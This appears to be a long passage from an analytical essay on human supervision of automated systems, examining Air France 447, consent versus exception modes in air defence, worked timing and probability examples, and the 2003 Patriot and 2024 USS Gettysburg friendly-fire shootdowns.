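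The original fault ended within about a minute, but by then the crew's actions had created a worse problem. The warning system then made that problem harder to understand. When the measured airspeed fell very low, the computers treated the readings from the angle sensors as invalid and silenced the stall warning, even though the aircraft was deep in a stall. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

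The crew had far more time than drivers get in takeover experiments, but the extra time did not help because they did not find an explanation that fitted what they saw and heard.

### Startle, training and display design

The BEA attributed much of the early mishandling to startle. The autopilot disconnected without warning during a quiet night cruise, and the investigators thought the shock had affected both how the co-pilot moved the controls and how the crew understood the problem. Landman and colleagues (2017) distinguish startle from surprise in their model of how pilots react to unexpected events. Startle is a brief reaction to something sudden and intense, while surprise comes from a mismatch between events and expectations and lasts until the person finds a new explanation. By that distinction, startle could explain the first pull on the controls, but surprise better explains the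 minutes of confusion that followed.

The BEA also identified training as a factor. Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude, where the air is thin and the aircraft responds differently, or dealing with unreliable airspeed there. In a 2014 article for *Vanity Fair*, the journalist and former pilot William Langewiesche argued more broadly that years of automated flying had left the crew without the basic skill to cope. The studies of fading skills in pilots make this plausible. But the BEA's narrower explanation would hold even if no skill had faded, because the co-pilots may never have learned what this situation demanded.

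Salmon, Walker and Stanton (2016) objected to the emphasis on the crew. They argued that the whole system of pilots, cockpit and aircraft lost situation awareness, because the knowledge needed to fly safely was spread between people and instruments and did not reach the people who needed it. The BEA had also criticised the cockpit's lack of a clear message that the airspeeds disagreed, and suggested that intermittent steering cues on the pilots' displays might have encouraged the nose-up inputs. The two sides disagree mainly about whether these faults were the background to the crew's error or the main explanation for it.

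The BEA examined more than a dozen similar losses of airspeed readings on other Airbus A330 and A340 flights. Those crews kept control of their aircraft, which shows that the cockpit design did not make a crash inevitable. But many of them had not followed the procedure for unreliable airspeed either, so their survival is weak evidence that they understood the fault better. Some may have been safe simply because they made smaller control movements.

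The recordings cannot show how much each factor contributed, and each has a different remedy. Practice with unexpected failures might have made the crew's first reaction gentler, and high-altitude training might have made the right response familiar. A louder stall warning would probably have done little for a crew who had already heard it for 54 seconds, but an instrument showing the angle at which the wings met the air might have helped them understand why it was sounding.

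## Time and choice in an automated weapon engagement

An air-defence supervisor may have less than half a minute to intervene, far less than the crew of Air France 447 had, but sometimes only has to press a button. How hard it is to intervene depends on what the button does and how much time is left when the supervisor first suspects a mistake.

### Four ways to intervene

*Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) sets out a widely used ten-step scale of automation, in which level 5 is management by consent and level 6 is management by exception. The operator can refuse a launch at level 5 and veto one at level 6. After launch, the operator may still be able to abort the interceptor. The operator can also switch off the automation and run the engagement by hand.

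| Intervention | Deadline | What the operator has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing consent | None for refusing, but a late approval may miss a real attacker | What the track is (level 2) |
| Vetoing a launch | The moment of launch | What the track is, and that the system is about to fire on it |
| Aborting a missile in flight | Shortly before the interceptor reaches its target | The same, plus which interceptor is heading for which track and how long it has left |
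| Taking over by hand | The last moment at which a manual engagement could still work | All three levels for every track that matters, and what the automation has already done |

An operator can refuse consent without any awareness by doing nothing, but it is hard to refuse the right shots and approve the rest. Vetoing a launch is harder than refusing consent because the operator must first notice that the launch is coming, and may lose several seconds by looking at another display.

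An operator deciding whether to abort a missile faces another level 3 question, which is whether there would be time to fire again if the track turned out to be hostile after all. Aborting also requires a radio link to the interceptor and some way to turn it aside or destroy it, which not every weapon has. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air-defence systems, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that operators should always be able to abort an attack.

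Taking manual control is the most demanding way to intervene, and in some tasks it is impossible. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives the example of landing in very poor visibility, which a pilot cannot do manually. The pilot can only give the automation new instructions, which can also be awkward. In a survey of pilots that Olson cites, more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding automation involved reprogramming it rather than taking manual control.

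Air-defence operators have a similar problem, because vetoing one launch does not change the label on the track, and the software may propose the same target again until somebody corrects it. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that the damage a faulty system can do depends on how long the operator takes to correct it after it fails. At worst, an autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. Correcting the error after one aircraft has been hit may therefore still prevent an attack on another.

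### How much time there is

Most public figures for engagement times come from officers talking to reporters, who do not always define when the clock starts and stops.

*USS Carney had 'seconds' to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024) quotes Commander Jeremy Robertson, whose American destroyer spent months defending shipping in the Red Sea. He said that an entire engagement with an anti-ship ballistic missile took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds". In that time the crew had to detect the missile, decide whether it was inbound and within reach, and make sure nobody was out on deck.

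*Largest Patriot Missile Salvo In U.S. Military History* (Altman, 2025) reports General Dan Caine's account of Iran's attack on Al Udeid air base in Qatar. Caine, the most senior American officer, said the Patriot crews defending the base knew they would have about 120 seconds "to either succeed or fail".

Close-in defence leaves less time. According to CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, a cruise missile came within a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's automated close-range gun destroyed it. American destroyers had shot down earlier missiles at eight miles or more. Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* gives the distance in nautical miles. Neither outlet gives a reaction time, but dividing the distance by an assumed missile speed of 300 metres per second gives a rough estimate. The same calculation works for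 a vehicle under rocket attack.

| Engagement | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot crews defending Al Udeid | About 120 seconds | The whole attack |
| Cruise missile eight nautical miles from a ship | About 49 seconds (calculated) | Flight time left |
| USS Carney against a ballistic missile | 9 to 20 seconds | Detection to the end of the crew's response |
| Cruise missile one nautical mile from a ship | About 6 seconds (calculated) | Flight time left |
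| Rocket fired at a vehicle from 150 metres | Half a second (calculated) | Whole flight |

In driving simulators, people took 2.7 seconds on average to touch the controls after an alert. Nobody can veto a vehicle's automatic protection in half a second, so the only human decision is whether to switch it on. An operator with six seconds has time to press a button, but probably not to find out whether that is the right decision.

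The two minutes at Al Udeid were short for the number of missiles involved. Altman notes that, according to President Trump, Iran had warned it would launch 14, and a retired air-defence colonel estimated that the defenders fired two to four interceptors at each. That makes 28 to 56 interceptor launches. One person approving them one by one over the full two minutes would have had between two and four seconds for each decision, but two American batteries and some Qatari crews shared the work.

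The targets in these cases were also easy to identify. The questions Robertson listed were about where the missile was going and whether the ship could reach it, not whose it was. Hardly anything else flies like a ballistic missile, and at Al Udeid the crews had been expecting an attack for hours. An aircraft that might be an airliner is slower, so it usually gives the operator more time, but it is much harder to identify.

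### An illustrative engagement

A worked example shows how quickly these seconds run out. The numbers are invented, though physically plausible.

A radar detects a missile 25 kilometres from a ship, approaching at 300 metres per second. The system classifies it and fires after 15 seconds, when the missile is 20.5 kilometres away. The interceptor averages 900 metres per second, so the two close at 1,200 metres per second and meet about 17 seconds after launch, or 32 seconds after detection. The supervisor has 15 seconds to veto the launch and up to 17 more to abort the interceptor, if the weapon allows that.

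Suppose the time the supervisor needs to reach a sound decision varies according to a lognormal distribution. This is a lopsided curve with a long tail of slow responses, like the takeover times in driving. The chance of deciding within *t* seconds is

P(T ≤ t) = Φ( ln(t / m) / σ )

where *m* is the median time, σ sets the spread and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.6 and a median of 12 seconds, about two thirds of decisions take between 7 and 22 seconds.

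| Median time to a sound decision | Decided before launch (15 s) | Decided before impact (32 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 64% | 95% |
| 18 seconds | 38% | 83% |

Six extra seconds of confusion reduce the chance of a timely veto from nearly two-thirds to well under half. The ability to abort in flight adds about 30 percentage points for the quicker supervisor and 45 for the slower one, so it helps most when the supervisor has been out of the loop. The actual gain would be somewhat smaller, because an abort sent in the last second or two may not take effect.

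The supervisor's window also depends on how long the designers make the system wait before firing. If it fired after 5 seconds, the quicker supervisor's chance of deciding before launch would fall from 64% to 7%. If it waited 30 seconds, the slower supervisor's chance would rise from 38% to 80%, but the interceptor would then meet the missile 12 kilometres from the ship instead of 15. The longer wait may be worthwhile against a single subsonic missile. In a larger raid, the ship might need the extra 15 seconds to fire again if the first shot missed, or to engage the next missile.

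Robertson's figures leave the supervisor less time. Even if the supervisor could use all nine seconds at the lower end of the range, the chance of reaching a sound decision in time would be 32% if the median decision time were 12 seconds, and 12% if it were 18.

The medians are assumptions, although Lu and colleagues found that people needed about 7 to 20 seconds to understand a motorway scene. The example also assumes that supervisors take the same time however urgent the engagement is. In driving studies, people respond faster when they have less time, but often respond worse, so a real supervisor would probably make more decisions before launch than in the example and get more of them wrong.

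### Why a supervisor without context defers

When a supervisor has time to decide and thinks a target looks friendly, whether that impression justifies overriding the system depends on how often the system is right.

In a second illustrative example, 2% of the tracks the system engages are friendly and 98% are hostile. Before looking at anything, the supervisor should think a given target 49 times more likely to be hostile than friendly. The strength of any new evidence is its likelihood ratio:

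L = P(evidence if the track is friendly) / P(evidence if the track is hostile)

Overriding makes sense when the expected cost of shooting exceeds the expected cost of holding fire, which works out as

L > 49 × (cost of letting an attacker through / cost of shooting a friend)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the evidence must be more than 49 times as likely for a friendly track as for a hostile one to justify a veto. Suppose the track is climbing, and 80% of friendly aircraft in the area climb but only 8% of attackers do. The ratio is 10, which raises the chance that the aircraft is friendly from 2% to 17%, so the supervisor should still let the system fire. A second, independent clue with a ratio of 5 would bring the combined ratio to 50, just enough to justify a veto.

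The threshold depends heavily on the relative harm of the two errors. If letting an attacker through is ten times worse than shooting down a friendly aircraft, because the ship may sink with hundreds of people on board, the evidence must be 490 times as likely from a friendly track as from a hostile one to justify a veto. If shooting down a friendly aircraft is ten times worse, as it might be when an airliner approaches a lightly manned radar post, a ratio of 4.9 is enough, and the climb alone justifies a veto. With no evidence either way, a supervisor should veto only if shooting down a friendly aircraft is more than 49 times worse than letting an attacker through.

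A supervisor who has lost situation awareness has little strong evidence, so deferring to the system is sensible and will be right 98 times in 100. But a supervisor who defers won't catch the other two cases, which are the reason for having a supervisor. Improving the software makes this worse by raising the threshold. If only 0.2% of engaged tracks were friendly and both kinds of error were weighted equally, the threshold would be 499. This is one way to derive Endsley's conundrum without assuming that anybody is lazy or inattentive.

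Evidence of automation bias can be hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Manzey and colleagues (2008) in which about half the participants followed a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid. Some may have failed to check the diagnosis. Others may have had a slight doubt but reasonably followed the aid because it was usually right.

Context can raise the supervisor's initial estimate of the chance that the track is friendly. Knowing that a friendly jet is due home from that direction might raise that estimate from 2% to 20%, which lowers the threshold from 49 to 4. Context can also supply information that the software lacks, such as a radio call or a flight schedule. This matters because evidence the software has already used should not be counted again. If the software took the climb into account when it labelled the track hostile, the 2% already reflects it, so noticing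 the climb should not change the supervisor's estimate.

The two examples together show that management by consent protects friendly aircraft better than management by exception but delays fire against attackers. Consider 1,000 engagements, 20 of them against friendly aircraft, and a supervisor who takes a median of 18 seconds to be ready to decide and then always decides correctly. Under management by exception, with launch at 15 seconds, the supervisor saves about 8 of the 20 friendly aircraft and the system fires on the other 12. Under management by consent, the system fires on none of them, but after 15 seconds about 600 of the 980 attackers are still flying towards the ship with no interceptor in the air, and after 30 seconds about 190 still are. This gives a navy that expects mass missile attacks an obvious reason to prefer exception, and a navy that operates near busy civilian air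 routes an obvious reason to avoid it.

### Simulator studies of consent and exception

Experiments have compared the two arrangements mostly with drones, which move more slowly than missiles. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had people control up to four simulated drones manually, by consent or by exception. Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* reports that consent gave the best performance and situation awareness. A follow-up by the same group in 2004 found no difference between consent and exception. Cummings and Mitchell also note that both studies applied one level of automation to flying, navigation and the mission, so the results cannot show which of these tasks benefited from the operator's approval.

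Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment came closer to a weapon engagement. Twelve people, including students, officer cadets and serving military personnel, each supervised four simulated drones sent to destroy air defences. Their software gave them one of four kinds of help: a table of information, a graphical timeline, a timeline with recommendations, or management by exception. Under management by exception, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the step in a box that appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand. The simulation ran at about four times normal speed, so operators may have had less time than that to respond.

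Participants occasionally received a message that headquarters had removed a target from the list. They still destroyed eight removed targets, seven of them in the busier of their two sessions, where they had nominally 36 chances to make this mistake. Those working under management by exception made more of these errors than those with either version of the timeline, and Cummings and Mitchell suspect complacency. They conclude that management by exception may be unsuitable for releasing weapons, even though it can improve overall performance.

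The evidence for complacency is thin. Only three participants received each kind of help, and the differences in errors were not statistically significant. Participants with the plain table also made more errors than those with timelines, and complacency about automatic firing cannot explain those errors because they fired every weapon themselves. They may have been too busy to take in the message, in which case the same error had opposite causes in the two groups.

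*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), a fuller account of the experiment, casts doubt on another result. Participants working under exception had the best level 2 awareness, which the later paper says was measured by their answers to questions sent during the task. The 2005 report gives the same statistics but says they come from observers' ratings, because the researchers had dropped the questions as unreliable. An observer can easily mistake a calm operator with little to do for a well-informed one. In both accounts, exception brought no gain in level 3 awareness, which an operator needs to foresee a wrong shot.

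For a weapons designer, the most useful measurement in the 2005 report is how long drones waited for attention, broken down by cause. Sometimes the operator was busy with that drone or another one, but for 63% of the waiting time in the calmer sessions and 72% in the busier ones, the operator had not realised that the drone needed anything. People who let more of this waiting time build up scored much worse (a correlation of −0.89). *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Mulitple UAVs* (2014) included such delays in a model of how many drones one person can handle. Even under management by exception, lost awareness cut the number by 36%. On an air-defence console, the equivalent of a waiting drone is a wrong launch that nobody has noticed, and the engagement continues in the meantime.

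Requiring an operator's consent also has weaknesses. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents in a simulator while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In each descent, either the instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation was about to carry it out wrongly. The pilots could refuse the proposed action, but they often missed the conflict and let the action proceed, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed this to poor feedback and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what the system would do.

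These were experienced professionals with a formal right to say no. Their main problem was incomplete level 3 awareness of the machine, because they knew what they had approved but not everything that would follow from it. A weapons operator might likewise approve an attack on one track without realising that the software will treat a second aircraft beside it as part of the same raid.

In *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, the doctoral thesis behind this work, Olson (1999) found that pilots detected fewer conflicts when they highly trusted air traffic control, as one might expect, but also when they had little trust in the automation. Teaching operators to be suspicious of the machine may therefore not help them catch its errors.

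Some pilots who notice a problem misdiagnose it. Olson's 2001 paper describes a simulator study in which the aircraft's computer loaded controllers' instructions automatically. Pilots became less aware of their altitude and were less likely to spot an instruction to "descend" to a height above them. When the aircraft climbed instead, some reacted late or started looking for a fault in the autopilot, which was following the instruction correctly. A weapon operator who searched for the wrong fault could use up an entire 15-second veto window.

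In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, an essay for a NATO-accredited air power centre, Cowen and Williams (2021) prefer management by consent to management by exception unless there is almost no time, because consent keeps the operator active. The experiments support this only in part. Requiring consent stops a shot from going ahead while the operator is distracted, but Olson and Sarter's pilots were active and still approved things they had not understood. Cowen and Williams would also have the operator criticise the plan and consider alternatives, which may help when there are minutes available but not in an engagement like Robertson's.

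### What carries over from cars and aircraft

The time to a first action probably transfers best from driving to weapons, because a supervisor at a console can press a button at least as quickly as a driver can take the wheel. Weapon crews also have more emergency training than most drivers, and sometimes more warning. The Patriot crews at Al Udeid had been ordered to point their launchers north before the missiles came. Threats to USS Carney, however, came irregularly. Robertson said that the ship faced none on some days and 19 on one day. The destroyer engaged Houthi weapons 51 times in about eight months, an average of roughly once every five days, and few crews have had as much practice.

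Training does not remove the problem. Olson recounts how the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, in 1995 accidentally set the computer to fly to a radio beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft began an almost complete U-turn in mountainous country. The crew were professionals with the relevant information in front of them, but they took nearly a minute to notice the turn. The aircraft later hit a mountain.

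Teams help if their members know different things. Altman describes an early-warning operator sitting beside the Patriot's tactical director, a lieutenant of 25 or 26, so one can watch for the attack while the other decides how to respond. Someone listening to the radio might also know that a friendly aircraft is coming home. But a second person reading the same symbol from the same software adds little, and passing on a doubt uses up seconds. The decision may still fall to one person. Fox News quoted Caine calling the lieutenant "the sole person responsible" for the base.

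A weapon operator's job is also harder than a driver's because an attacker may try to deceive the operator, for example by flying along a civilian air route or imitating a friendly aircraft's signals. Such deception weakens the evidence that would justify a veto. In the earlier example, if 40% of attackers climbed like airliners instead of 8%, a climbing track would be weaker evidence of an airliner, and the likelihood ratio would drop from 10 to 2.

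An air-defence operator mainly has to work out whether an aircraft is hostile, whereas a driver can see a lorry through the windscreen and has to avoid it whoever owns it. Lu and colleagues did not test a task like the operator's, so their 7 to 20 seconds may well be too short for it.

Drivers also normally face one hazard at a time. Chen and colleagues report a study by Cummings and Guerlain in which people could manage up to 16 missiles before their performance declined, but these participants were redirecting missiles in flight, not deciding whether each target was an enemy. Switching between engagements can also reduce awareness. Ruff and Calhoun describe an experiment in which people moving from one drone's camera to another's made better decisions if the display first zoomed out to show the surrounding area. The fully automatic version of that transition took 7.5 seconds, half the veto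 window in the illustrative engagement.

Overloaded operators cope by dropping tasks. One of Cummings and Mitchell's participants concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to control all four, left one circling a target for nearly five minutes, and missed six. Concentrating on a few drones is a good strategy when the others can circle harmlessly. But in a weapon engagement under management by exception, the system carries out the neglected engagements unsupervised, while under management by consent it does not fire at the incoming missiles the operator neglects. Most of the Red Sea interceptions up to early 2024 involved only one or two targets at a time, and Navy Times quoted a warning that nobody yet knew how crews would handle larger salvos.

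The most important difference is that a weapons supervisor has no safe default. A confused driver can usually brake, and a pilot can often hold the aircraft level and work through a checklist. Neither action is always safe, but both give the operator more time. For a weapons supervisor, holding fire may lose the ship, and letting the system fire may kill the people on an airliner. If the supervisor waits to find out more, the engagement mode already selected determines whether the system fires in the meantime.

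## Air-defence shoot-downs and what they show

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. A supervised weapon can hit the wrong aircraft for many reasons, so these losses alone do not prove that people who supervise automated weapons lose situation awareness. Four questions help to determine whether lost awareness was the cause in a given case.

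- Was the machine in charge, or did a person decide to fire?
- Had the crew been monitoring passively beforehand?
- Was correct information available to them?
- Did they have time to use it?

The out-of-the-loop account best fits shoot-downs in which the system was in control and a passive crew failed to use correct information. If the crew were busy throughout, overload is a more likely explanation. If no correct information reached them, an attentive crew could have made the same mistake.

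### Patriot's two modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control van and several launchers, and reports to a battalion headquarters. Its computers classify each track and, according to MIT Technology Review, show the results as icons on a screen in the van.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the system's two firing modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, or management by consent, the computer supports the engagement but cannot fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, or management by exception, it fires unless an operator stops it.

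One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, Safeguard's users would have tolerated a high risk of error. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are friendly aircraft as well as missiles. Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that the logic was too brittle to use against aircraft, and when the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

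That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi Scud missiles left too little time for semi-automatic engagements and crews switched to automatic. Hawley argues that the Army came out of the war overconfident and began to rely on the automatic mode without asking whether it suited airspace full of friendly aircraft.

People could influence an automatic engagement at only a few points, which Hawley calls "decision leverage points". Commanders could choose the mode, or keep the launchers on standby so that nothing could fire. Once an engagement began, an operator could halt it or abort the interceptor in flight. Beyond allowing or stopping an engagement, operators could do little to adjust the software's choices.

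### The Tornado

Just before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into the loss of the second one.

The Tornado had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot battery watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles detected it. The battery's software matched the descent to the profile of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, and the battery's crew saw a symbol on their screen showing one coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification, friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but it received no reply. The crew then fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed,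 and killed both men in the Tornado.

According to the Ministry of Defence, the Patriot crew launched the missile. The summary does not name the firing mode, but Scharre writes that the battery was in the mode that requires human approval and that the operator approved the launch. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode", a term the inquiry used for a battery working without a direct link to its battalion headquarters, not for a weapon that fires by itself.

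People therefore decided to act on a label that the software had assigned. They noticed the track in time, so automation bias, the acceptance of wrong advice from a machine, explains the shot better than a lapse of vigilance does.

The British inquiry put the crew's available time at about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The British figure is probably more reliable, because the inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, while Hawley mentions the shorter time in passing while discussing ballistic missiles. Both could be right if the crew used only a few seconds of the minute available. Their training would have encouraged that, since it taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

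Waiting would probably have kept the crew from shooting down the Tornado. The inquiry concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew thought a missile was flying at their own radar, so waiting would have seemed to risk their lives.

Little of the correct information available reached the van. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could contact battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked the wider picture of air traffic. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without setting off a cockpit warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used, but those codes might not have helped because a power failure could have stopped both signals.

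The crew might still have had reason to doubt the label. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered models from around the world, and the inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The crew's training had the same weakness, because it concentrated on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or on spotting false alarms.

### The F/A-18

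The second loss came on 2 April and involved the automatic mode. Most of the sequence of events comes from Hawley and CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations.

1. After the Tornado loss, commanders put the launchers on standby but left the batteries in automatic mode. They apparently wanted a second look before anything fired.
2. A Patriot battalion moved forward to the Karbala Gap in central Iraq to protect advancing troops from a feared chemical attack.
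3. Two F/A-18s returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad flew into the battalion's radar coverage. An early-warning aircraft was tracking them as friendly. Patriot was tracking them as unknown and did not match its tracks to the friendly ones.
4. Patriot reported a ballistic missile heading for the area it was defending.
5. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare.
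6. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired within seconds.
7. The interceptor hit one of the F/A-18s and killed the pilot.

Only standby had been preventing an automatic launch, so taking the launchers off standby amounted to an order to fire. Hawley thinks the tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The director failed to project what the machine would do, which is a failure of level 3 awareness. The pilots Olson and Sarter studied made a similar mistake by approving actions without foreseeing what the automation would do next.

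Accounts differ on what Patriot had detected. According to CNA, the software mistook the leading F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. Hawley writes that Patriot was tracking a missile that did not exist, and that investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. In this account, the interceptor switched on its own seeker near the supposed target, found nothing there, and locked on to the F/A-18 nearby. Scharre treats the lock-on as possible but unproven.

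Whether the operator could have caught the error depends partly on which account is right. If the software had mislabelled the F/A-18, checking the early-warning aircraft's data could have exposed the mistake. If the missile track was false, the F/A-18 was a separate object on the screen, and knowing that it was friendly would not have shown that there was no missile.

CNA blames the operator for not following the available information beforehand and for not examining the track before giving the order. An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair and an example of hindsight bias, because the crew had done what their training and commanders had taught them. The board may have been right that there was enough evidence to abort, but someone who did not expect a launch would first have had to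 work out why one had happened.

### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how the service had got into a position where such losses could happen. He described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team read the investigators' documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

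Hawley traced the losses to design decisions made years earlier. As in the plants Bainbridge described, engineers had left operators the tasks that could not be automated, and nobody had worked out exactly what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but this was not included in crew training or procedures.

Training made matters worse because crews got little practice with ambiguous tracks. They practised fixed routines, which the Army's own board criticised as "rote drills", and qualified by performing them correctly. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, even if it formally needs the crew's approval.

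According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed for situation awareness "have atrophied". "Atrophied" may be the wrong word for younger officers, because those who joined after 1991 may never have learned to keep track of all the aircraft in the area.

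Hawley's diagnosis combines several problems that call for different remedies. Hawley (2017) illustrates the loss of situation awareness with Vane's remark about boredom and panic, which describes a crew that has stopped following events and must catch up quickly. The 2007 report emphasises undue trust more. The F/A-18 shoot-down fits the loss of situation awareness fairly well. The Tornado shoot-down fits undue trust, because the crew were already watching the track when they accepted its label.

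The evidence for long passive monitoring is also indirect. Hawley's team arrived more than a year after the losses, and nobody had measured the crews' awareness at the time. Hawley had warned the Army in 1992, before the losses, about using the automatic mode, which makes the diagnosis more credible. But having made that prediction, he may also have been inclined to see the evidence as confirming it.

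### Identification equipment and the air picture

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, named three main shortcomings, and only the third concerned how crews worked with the automation.

The first was IFF. The encrypted system "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises. The more often friendly transponders fail, the weaker the evidence that an aircraft that doesn't answer is an enemy, so operators could learn little from a missing reply.

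The second was the lack of a shared air picture. Patriot batteries, early-warning aircraft and Navy ships could not reliably exchange tracks or tell when two of them were following the same object. A battery could be "very much alone", as the panel put it. Operators could not make up for the missing data by being more vigilant.

The third was a largely automatic way of operating, designed for heavy missile attacks. But in this war Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged. The panel wanted operators to have more oversight and control.

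The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors in the Tornado loss. Only one, firing doctrine and training, directly concerned how the crew made decisions. The others included the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the missing communications and the route that planners had given the aircraft. The inquiry concluded that a working transponder would have prevented both the classification and the shot.

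The British findings suggest that the three safeguards that failed simultaneously in the Tornado loss (target classification, IFF and the operator) were not independent, although Scharre describes them as such. The software used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for classifying a missile, and the operator relied on that classification. A single failed transponder could therefore weaken all three safeguards.

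A human check adds much less protection when the person sees only what the machine sees, because the same bad information can mislead both. Suppose three safeguards each fail once in 100 cases. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million cases. If the first failure gives each of the others a 50% chance of failing, all three fail together once in 400 cases.

### Changes after the losses

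After the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to request approval, so the rule largely removed Patriot from the war. No more ballistic missiles came, and the units fired no more interceptors. The Air Force still controlled Patriot engagements when Hawley wrote in 2017.

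The Army later revised the software and added oversight to the decisions leading to a shot. It tried out a battalion-level coordination centre, modelled partly on the combat centres of Navy cruisers, because it no longer considered two people in a van enough to run an engagement. It also made changes to training, including teaching crews to question the system's classifications. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

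These changes did not eliminate the problem. When the Army tested the revised software in 2006, simulated shots at friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent", in Hawley's words. Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems behind the 2003 losses, but a year later Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Hawley had worked on such tests, which makes his account more credible. The Army began testing a newer software version in 2016 that was still meant to improve IFF and reduce false tracks, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing.

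Scharre nevertheless sees a benefit in human supervision. Operators failed to stop two individual shots, but commanders prevented the repeated errors that he fears from a weapon nobody can halt. The conditions behind the Tornado loss could easily have recurred. Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training, and a day or so after the loss a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired back and destroyed the radar without killing anyone. Commanders had hours or days to act, while the operators had seconds or at most about a minute.

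### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after both crew members had ejected, and the second passed just behind another. The Navy published a heavily redacted investigation on 4 December 2025.

The ship's captain, not the machine, decided to fire. The crew had also been busy that night. The strike group had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen a few hours earlier, and the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than expected. Air Force Times reports that commanders then switched some of the strike aircraft to defending the ships, and that the captain was surprised enough to call superiors about it.

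Much of the equipment that should have identified the aircraft was unreliable. Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been deteriorating for weeks and had failed completely for about three hours that evening. The cruiser's IFF system had also broken down repeatedly. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and that the early-warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble.

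According to The Washington Times (2025), the ship's combat centre changed shifts while the F/A-18s were returning, and the new operators did not know that IFF was down. They also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The F/A-18s appeared as unknown contacts, and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

Investigators concluded that the captain "had low situational awareness" and that the team in the combat centre could not help restore it. They still held the captain responsible, because other information should have shown that the aircraft were friendly. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* quotes their verdict that the decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". The investigators also criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology.

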